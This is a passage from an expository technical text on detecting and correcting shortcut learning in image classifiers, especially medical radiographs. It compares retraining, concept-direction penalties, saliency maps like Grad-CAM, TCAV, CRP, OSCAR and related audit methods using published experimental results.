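Suppression can also fail when a network does use the shortcut. On coloured digits, the networks had learned to use colour, but suppressing it lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the directions for colour also contained information about the digits' shapes. So if suppressing the tag makes the grades worse, the engineer cannot conclude that the network did not use the tag.

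### Retraining without the link

Retraining tests whether the link in the training data caused the problem. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs. They selected the training images so that most men had the fluid and most women did not, with sex and diagnosis matching this pattern in 95% of cases. They tested the networks on the ordinary test images and on a selection with the link reversed.

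The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.79 on the first test set and 0.46 on the second, no better than guessing. After the team retrained with the rare combinations repeated until all four were equally common, the AUCs were 0.88 and 0.84. The first network's drop on the reversed data shows that it relied on signs of the patient's sex, and the retrained network's results show that breaking the link in the training data largely prevents this.

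After retraining, a nearest-neighbour classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the part of the representation reserved for the diagnosis. Its accuracy was 67%, compared with 85% before retraining and 50% for guessing. Adding a penalty on the statistical dependence between the diagnosis and sex parts of the representation lowered this to 54%, but the AUC on the reversed data rose only to 0.85. So if a probe can still predict the tag after retraining, that does not mean the correction failed.

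Retraining takes the most work of the three interventions because it requires the training data, a label for the feature on every image, and several runs to average out random variation. It also produces a different network, so it gives only indirect evidence about the one already in use. If the engineer removes suspect examples instead of rebalancing, she needs the control described for influence scores, which is to remove the same number of images chosen at random.

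### Penalising the gradient along a concept direction

A cheaper option is to fine-tune the existing network so that it becomes insensitive to the concept. The method of Dreyer and colleagues, RR-ClArC, uses a CAV $h$ for the unwanted feature and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot h\big)^2$$

The term in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV uses. In the earlier table of five radiographs, radiograph A had a sensitivity of 1.00 and radiograph C had −0.20, so their penalties before multiplying by $\lambda$ are 1 and 0.04. Because the sensitivity is squared, the penalty falls only as the sensitivity approaches zero, whether the tag originally raised or lowered the score. The layers up to the one with the CAV stay fixed during fine-tuning, because if they changed, the CAV might no longer represent the tag.

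In one experiment, Dreyer and colleagues brightened the hand radiographs of one class. A VGG-16 network trained on these data estimated bone age correctly for 78.8% of normal test images but only 49.8% of brightened ones. Ten passes of fine-tuning with the RR-ClArC penalty raised accuracy on brightened images to 77.7% and left accuracy on normal images unchanged. An older method, which penalises gradients at the pixels where the artifact lies, did not help because brightness covers the whole image. It also increased training time by about 73%, compared with 20% for RR-ClArC.

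The correction depends on how accurately the CAV captures the artifact's direction. In the experiments with planted artifacts, pattern-based CAVs aligned more closely with the true change in activation than CAVs from linear classifiers did, and correcting with them led to higher accuracy on the altered images. If $\lambda$ is too large, the penalty also removes useful information.

Even a perfect direction can represent a feature the model needs to recognize other classes. The team planted a timestamp in photographs of tench, a type of fish. Suppressing the timestamp for all classes lowered accuracy on classes such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard", where digits are a legitimate feature. When RR-ClArC applied the penalty only to the "tench" score, accuracy on the other classes stayed about the same. An auditor who sees accuracy fall after suppressing a concept should check which classes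 lost accuracy.

### Reveal2Revise: from a few images to a corrected network

These corrections need a set of images known to contain the artifact, and collecting it by hand is slow. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) extends the Reveal2Revise pipeline to do much of this work.

The pipeline starts with a few suspicious images, for example from an unusual cluster of relevance scores. It fits a CAV to them, ranks all the other images by the dot product of their activations with the CAV, and shows the highest-ranked ones to a person, who corrects the labels. It then refits the CAV and repeats until the labels stop changing. This also finds images that earlier annotators overlooked, including skin photographs with rulers and chest radiographs with pacemakers.

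The pipeline locates the artifact by tracing the dot product back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation and turning the resulting heatmap into a mask. Finally, it reduces the network's reliance on the artifact, for instance with RR-ClArC, and retests the network on clean images and on images with the artifact added.

Pahde and colleagues tried this on four medical tasks, planting an artifact in part of one class each time:

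| Task | Planted artifact |
|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Dark circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| Digestive tract | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| Enlarged heart, on chest radiographs | Extra brightness in 10% of images with the condition |
| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | Noise in the first second of one channel, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

They measured the ranking by AUC and by average precision. Average precision is calculated by taking, at each affected image's rank, the share of images ranked so far that are affected, and averaging those shares. If the affected images rank first, second and fourth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92. The image results below are for a ResNet50 network, with the ranking from its best layer, and the corrections use RR-ClArC.

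| Task | Ranking, AUC and average precision | Accuracy with artifact, before and after | Accuracy on clean data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.99 and 0.92 | 28%, then 76% | 87%, then 86% |
| Digestive tract | 1.00 and 0.96 | 62%, then 96% | 97%, then 97% |
| Enlarged heart | 1.00 and 1.00 | 44%, then 79% | 81%, then 82% |
| ECGs | – | 94%, then 96% | 96%, then 96% |

The ECG accuracy understates most of the problem because it covers 23 conditions. With the noise added, the network wrongly reported a thickened ventricle in 43% of the recordings without one, and the correction lowered this to 9%. Prototypes of the network's predictions had already revealed the noise, because one prototype covered half of the recordings in that class, exactly the share that contained the noise.

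Real artifacts were also easy to retrieve from a suitable layer. For pacemakers, a late layer of VGG-16 gave an AUC of 0.98 and an average precision of 0.87, while an early layer gave only 0.70 and 0.16. Locating artifacts worked less well. The best timestamp masks had an overlap of 0.68 with the true region (shared area divided by combined area). For the dark circle, the overlap never exceeded 0.16 because the networks responded only to its border.

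The ranking finds radiographs that contain the tag, but the tag may not have affected the network's grade for all of them. To find the radiographs where it did, the engineer can cover the tag in each retrieved image and record which grades change.

Re-evaluation revealed two kinds of failed correction. Subtracting the direction of the dark circle from every activation in a VGG-16 network lowered its accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%. Doing this only when an image seemed to contain the circle kept clean accuracy at 84%. In vision transformers, RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity along the corrected direction to zero on all three image tasks, yet accuracy on images with the artifact rose only from 27% to 31% for skin lesions and from 25% to 31% for enlarged hearts, and did not change for the digestive tract. The networks may have encoded the artifacts in other directions too.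 Zero sensitivity along the corrected direction is therefore weak evidence of success, and the engineer should repeat the test with pasted tags.

### When a second shortcut remains

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones. It criticises the usual evaluations because they check only whether a model avoids the known shortcuts.

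Alavi's analysis shows that correcting one shortcut can do harm even if the network's use of the other stays the same. Suppose the joint always adds 2 points in favour of the right grade, while the tag adds or subtracts 1.5 and the scanner 2.5, depending on whether they point to the right grade. The grade is right if the total is positive. Retraining on images with randomly assigned tags removes the tag's contribution:

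| Misleading features | Total before | Total after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.5 |
| Tag | 3 | 4.5 |
| Scanner | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tag and scanner | −2 | −0.5 |

The radiographs on which only the scanner is misleading are now graded incorrectly. They were graded correctly before because the tag helped outweigh the scanner. The worst total has still improved, from −2 to −0.5.

Alavi found that randomising one shortcut in training could lower accuracy on images where another was misleading. The test used a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising only the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising only the watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images with a misleading background. With both randomised, worst-group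 accuracy reached 98.2%.

Faulty edits also lowered accuracy more when a second shortcut remained. With only the backgrounds randomised, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edited training images showed the wrong kind of bird for their label.

The same arithmetic can make the spurious score miss a shortcut. In the first row of the table, reversing only the tag lowers the total from 6 to 3, and reversing only the scanner lowers it from 6 to 1. Neither changes the grade, but reversing both does. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs with eight planted shortcuts, any one of which the others could outweigh. A test that counted changed predictions found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring how much each edit changed the class score, even when the prediction stayed the same, revealed all eight.

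## Comparing these methods with Grad-CAM and other saliency maps

The engineer could have started with heatmaps. Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, with no concept images, training data or list of suspected features. If the hospital tag raised the score for severe arthritis, the heatmap would probably highlight the corner of the radiograph containing the tag. Researchers have tested whether engineers can trust what a heatmap highlights or leaves out by deliberately damaging networks and by planting shortcuts in them.

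### Heatmaps from randomised networks

A heatmap can help find faults in a network only if it changes when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two tests of whether heatmaps do. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The networks ranged from simple ones for handwritten digits to Inception v3 for ImageNet.

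| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Mixed |
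| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backprop | Failed |

The two methods that failed produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. An auditor could see a sharply outlined knee in such a map without learning anything about the network.

The mixed results come from the multiplication by pixel values. The background of a handwritten digit is all zeros, so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is. The digit's shape therefore appears even in the map of a random network. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the values, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. But someone looking only at the brightness of the maps could still make out the bird in the photograph.

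Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in an image without a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues explain this using a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter outputs around it are positive, and this pattern changes at edges but stays constant in uniform areas. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

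Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed visibly in both tests, although the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how similar two images are, stayed high for Grad-CAM too. Passing means only that a map depends on what the network has learned, so the map can still mislead about why the network gave a particular grade.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The story of the engineer comes from the 2022 study in which Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. They trained networks to grade arthritis in knee radiographs, sort hand radiographs into five age groups, and recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a signal in the training images of one class, either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They kept only networks that, judged by their spurious score, clearly relied on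 one signal (faulty) or on none of them (normal).

Three measures compare the explanations from these networks:

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | The faulty network's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal explanation that marks only the signal | The method finds a signal that the user already suspects |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | The faulty and the normal network's explanations of a clean image | A user who sees only clean images gets no warning |
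| False alarm (FAM) | The normal and the faulty network's explanations of an image with the signal | The method may blame the signal even if the network ignores it |

The team measured similarity between heatmaps with SSIM, treating values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They did not test Grad-CAM, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. The table shows two of the four methods on the hand radiographs. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave values close to those of the gradient.

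| Measure | Gradient, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided Backprop, tag | Guided Backprop, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps mostly missed the blur. They marked the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network ignored it. On dog photographs with a tag, the gradient maps of normal networks had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal "tag only" map, compared with 0.71 for the faulty networks. A bright tag in a heatmap was therefore no evidence of a shortcut. Guided Backprop matched the tag best, but its maps barely change when the network is random, and an edge detector would also mark a tag full of sharp letters.

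The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. The team concludes from them that heatmaps of clean images don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe. Yet 0.37 is weak similarity by their own rule, so the maps of the faulty and normal networks did differ. That difference would be of little use to the engineer, who has no normal network for comparison. Two normal networks might also differ by as much.

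TCAV did better with visible signals. The team tested the planted signal alongside parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV detected the tag and the stripe but not the blur, and it did not flag the signals in normal networks. But when the team left the planted signal off the list of concepts, the scores for the anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks, so they gave no indication that a concept was missing.

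The team also ranked training images by influence. When the query image contained the signal and the network was faulty, more of the top-ranked training images also contained the signal, even when the signal was the blur. The engineer would have to choose a query containing the signal and then notice what the top-ranked images had in common. A common quality check, the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the query, could even reassure her, because this share went up in the faulty networks. One limitation is that the team calculated influence on a linear model trained to imitate each network, not on the network itself.

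Concept discovery doesn't need a predefined list of concepts. The team tried one such method, ACE, which cuts images into segments and tests groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it did not work for the stripe or the blur. They did not test newer discovery methods, such as CRAFT and sparse autoencoders.

### The study with 200 people

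To find out whether people could use the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge networks that recognise dog breeds. Some participants learned in advance which spurious signals might be present. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control group, only the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

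| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who used TCAV and knew about the signal rejected the faulty network. This fits the other results, because TCAV gives the signal its own score, and a person who knows that the signal is spurious can see from the chart whether the network relies on it.

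SmoothGrad and TCAV helped the participants who had not been told slightly. With either method, their median rating was 3 for the faulty network and 4 for the normal one, while the control group's was 4 for both. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital is unlikely to withdraw a network because its reviewers are undecided. Influential images made no difference to the median.

### A classifier in place of the user

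Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the three measures use a different scale for each type of explanation, so they can't show whether heatmaps are better than influential examples. The measures also lack a clear zero point. When the team replaced heatmaps with pure noise, cause for concern and false alarm were both 0.996, compared with 0.991 and 0.990 for ideal heatmaps.

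Their alternative uses a classifier in place of the user. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks from different starting weights. They took explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, using new images. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

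The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were as good as possible, its loss in bits would be

$$\ell\approx1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{faulty}},P_{\text{normal}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions of explanations. It is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The classifiers were rarely good enough for this to hold, which is why the team reports accuracy instead.

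The tasks were to recognise shapes in two sets of artificial images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects). The artifacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The study used TracIn for influential examples, Integrated Gradients for heatmaps, and Concept Model Extraction for concepts, so it did not cover Grad-CAM or TCAV either.

| Artifact and images | Influential examples | Heatmaps | Concepts |
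|---|---|---|---|
| Square, dSprites | 0.887 | 0.799 | 0.715 |
| Noise, dSprites | 0.795 | 0.717 | 0.744 |
| Square, 3dshapes | 0.675 | 1.00 | 0.595 |
| Noise, 3dshapes | 0.703 | 0.987 | 0.569 |

All the explanations contained information about the shortcut, but their ranking depended on the dataset. Influential examples were best on dSprites, and heatmaps were almost perfect on 3dshapes. The 3dshapes heatmaps revealed the square with 100% accuracy even for images without the square and outside the class linked to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign in those maps that a person might have used to spot it.

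The two studies seem to disagree because they tested different things. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, a person looked at explanations from a single network and judged whether something was wrong. The classifier in the other study was trained on explanations from 140 networks, each labelled as faulty or normal, and all the faulty ones had the same artifact as those in the test. It could therefore learn small differences that a person would not find meaningful. The heatmaps of clean images in the earlier study were only weakly similar, which would be consistent with such differences.

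The signal was also unknown only in a limited sense. The classifier never received a description of the square, but someone had to plant it in 100 networks before the classifier could learn to detect its effects. An engineer who doesn't suspect a hospital tag can't build that training set. The result is more encouraging for people who design explanation methods than for people who read heatmaps today, because the maps contain information that explanation methods could bring out.

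### Judging the effect of a black border

One study did compare Grad-CAM directly with a concept method. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method, CRP for short, that splits a heatmap into one map per concept. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that PCX uses to score concepts, and follows the relevance all the way back to the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to the input $z_j$ of unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, then CRP passes back

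$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to the chosen concept and 0 otherwise. Ordinary LRP is the same formula without $\delta_j$.

Suppose the score for "severe" is 10, and at one layer a unit that responds to letters receives 6 of those points and a unit that responds to narrow joints receives the other 4. LRP merges all 10 into one heatmap. CRP can trace the 6 and the 4 back separately, producing one map of the tag and another of the joint. Next to each map, CRP shows the images from the dataset in which the same unit had the most relevance, so the reader can work out what the unit responds to.

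Achtibat and colleagues used CRP on an ImageNet photograph of a safe and found units that responded to a watermark across the middle. They then searched for other classes in which one of these units was highly relevant, and found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The white lettering is so fine that people easily overlook it. The same unit also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it would have damaged legitimate predictions.

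For the user study, the team trained two networks on images with a thick black border. The border appeared in only 30 classes for one network, where it became a shortcut, and around every image for the other, so it carried no information. The 125 participants, 25 for each method, all knew about the border. They saw explanations of 14 predictions, seven from each network, and had to say whether the border had affected each prediction. SHAP, one of the methods, estimates how much each segment of the image contributes by covering segments in different combinations.

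| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Grad-CAM was the best of the ordinary heatmaps, but its users raised many false alarms. They recognised 75% of the cases in which the border mattered, but also blamed the border in 47% of the cases in which it did not. For CRP, these figures were 89% and 27%. Users' confidence did not indicate their accuracy, since users of Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did barely better than chance.

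The comparison favours CRP in one respect, because its users saw the four most relevant concepts with a suggested name for each, while Grad-CAM users had to interpret a coloured patch without any words. An automatic labelling program suggested the names, and the researchers corrected them where necessary. Part of the gap may be due to these names, and an auditor who has to name the concepts herself may do less well. CRP also gives her more to read, which may be why its users found it the least clear. In one layer with 512 units, it took 58 units on average to account for 85% of the relevance in favour of a prediction.

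### A corner mark that Grad-CAM found

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, September 2026) gives more favourable evidence for Grad-CAM. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from cars in the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. A second network had the same task, but every car image in its training set had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. The table gives each network's accuracy and how often the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the square or, in clean images, where the square would have been.

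| Network and test images | Accuracy | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network, marked images | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Faulty network, marked images | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Faulty network, clean images | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

Grad-CAM raised no false alarms here, and its maps could reveal the problem even on clean images. Someone who saw them repeatedly peak in the same empty corner might well suspect a shortcut without ever having seen the white square. The gradient-based maps in the 2022 study did not seem to make this possible.

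The experiment is a classroom demonstration with one network of each kind, in a book that Birchfield produced mostly with a language model. It is also an easy case for a heatmap, because the mark was conspicuous and never moved. If the mark had appeared in a different place each time, the maps of clean images would not have highlighted a single corner, and a blur over the background is not confined to a corner either. Still, the result is a good reason to look at Grad-CAM maps early in an audit, when they take almost no effort.

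### Combining heatmaps over a dataset

Reading heatmaps is laborious largely because auditors go through them one at a time. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) instead clusters the LRP heatmaps of a whole dataset, so the auditor looks at a few groups of similar maps. The auditor does not need to suspect a particular bias beforehand. The 2019 paper that introduced SpRAy reported a watermark on about 20% of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC image dataset.

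Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that SpRAy groups maps by where they are bright. A watermark that appears in any of four corners would probably end up in four clusters. Their own method, Segment Attribution Tables, groups by name instead. A segmentation model outlines the parts of each image, such as eyes, mane and watermark. The method then averages the heatmap values $A_p$ over the $Z_k$ pixels of each segment $M_k$:

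$$\bar a_k=\frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{p\in M_k}A_p$$

It ranks the segments in each image by this average and combines the ranks across the dataset. Dividing by the number of pixels means a small artifact can rank above a larger segment with a higher total. For example, a tag of 200 pixels with a total of 100 has an average of 0.5, so it ranks above a knee of 10,000 pixels with a total of 1,000, whose average is 0.1.

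To test the method, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. The watermark stood out in the table once at least 15% of the zebras in the training data had one. Comparing accuracy on clean and marked test images was a much less sensitive test. With watermarks on 25% of the training zebras, the two accuracies differed by only 3.6 percentage points, because the network had also learned to recognise the zebras themselves. But the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of twelve segments, and all the test images for the table contained one. The segmentation model can also generate segments without a list, but then the watermark appears in the table only if the model segments it separately.

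OSCAR, described in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), needs no named segments. It divides all images into the same regions, for example with a grid, and ranks the regions by their average heatmap value, usually from Grad-CAM. It does this for three networks: the one under audit, one that predicts a sensitive attribute such as the patient's sex, and one trained for the original task on data in which the attribute and the label are balanced. It then takes the median rank of each region over the test images to get one ranking per network.

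If the audited network ranks the regions much as the sex predictor does, it may be using signs of sex, or all three networks may favour the centre of the image. OSCAR therefore removes from both rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, then correlates the remainders. This partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 for networks with a planted link between the label and gender or sex, in face photographs, chest radiographs and brain scans. As Achara and colleagues weakened the link in the training data, the correlation fell, approaching zero for the radiographs and becoming negative for the faces.

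Linear probes gave no such signal. For one architecture trained on the faces, a probe predicted gender with an AUC of 0.98 when the link was strongest and 0.97 when the training data were nearly balanced, even though the network trained on the nearly balanced data did far better on its worst group. This is another case where a network encodes an attribute without relying on it to the same degree.

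OSCAR's main advantage is that nobody has to recognise the shortcut by eye, which helps with brain scans, where people can't reliably see a patient's sex. But it requires two additional networks, roughly aligned images and a label for the attribute. Anyone with such labels can compute worst-group accuracy, which exposes the bias more directly, but OSCAR also maps the regions responsible.

### The methods side by side

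None of these studies compared Grad-CAM with TCAV or influential examples on the same shortcut. The table's entries on false alarms and cost therefore come from different experiments and allow only a rough comparison. The two percentages are from the study with the black border.

| Method | What it needs | Faults it can find | Must the suspect be known? | False alarms | Cost | Demands on the reader |
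|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution tests | Two samples and a way to represent them | Differences between datasets | No | Harmless differences in large samples | Low | Find out what differs and whether it matters |
| Prototypes and criticisms | Data and a measure of similarity | Foreign clusters, rare groups, odd examples | No | Unusual but valid examples | Low to moderate | Look through images of several classes |
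| PCX | The network's inner layers and training images | Wrong kinds of object, shortcuts, unusual predictions | No | Rare but valid predictions | Moderate | Interpret units and prototypes |
| Influence on a prediction | The network, its training data and, for TracIn, checkpoints | Training examples behind a mistake | The query must show the fault | Examples with large gradients | High | Spot what the examples share and compare with a baseline |
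| Self-influence | The same | Scattered wrong labels | No | Rare examples with correct labels | Moderate to high | Check the flagged labels |
| TCAV | The network's inner layers and concept images | Reliance on a named concept | Yes | Correlated concepts, badly chosen images | Low | Choose images, layers and controls |
| ICON | Activations and labels for many concepts | Reliance on one of several correlated concepts | It must be on the list | Few, but it can miss the weaker of two concepts in use | Low once the labels exist | Judge the unexplained share |
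| Concept discovery | Images and activations, from the audited network or another encoder | Unsuspected shortcuts and biases in the data | No | Harmless or unfaithful concepts | Moderate to high | Name and judge every concept |
| CRP | The network's inner layers and reference images | Visible features behind a prediction | No, but the user study told people what to look for | 27% | Low per image | Read several concepts per image |
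| Grad-CAM | A convolutional network's inner layers and one image | Visible shortcuts with a clear location | Not to compute a map, but often to interpret it | 47% | Very low | Read many maps and guess what each region means |
| SpRAy | Heatmaps for a whole dataset | Shortcuts that stay in one place | No | Clusters that reflect only position | Moderate | Interpret the clusters |
| Segment Attribution Tables | Heatmaps and named segments | Visible shortcuts, even rare or moving ones | It must be a named segment | Errors in the segmentation | Moderate | Judge which segments should matter |
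| OSCAR | Attribute labels, aligned images and two more networks | Reliance on an attribute, even one that people can't see | Yes | Similar rankings without a shared cause | High | Interpret correlations and maps |
| Adding the feature to clean images | Predictions and image editing | A shortcut that changes predictions | Yes | Side effects of the editing | Low | Check the edited images |
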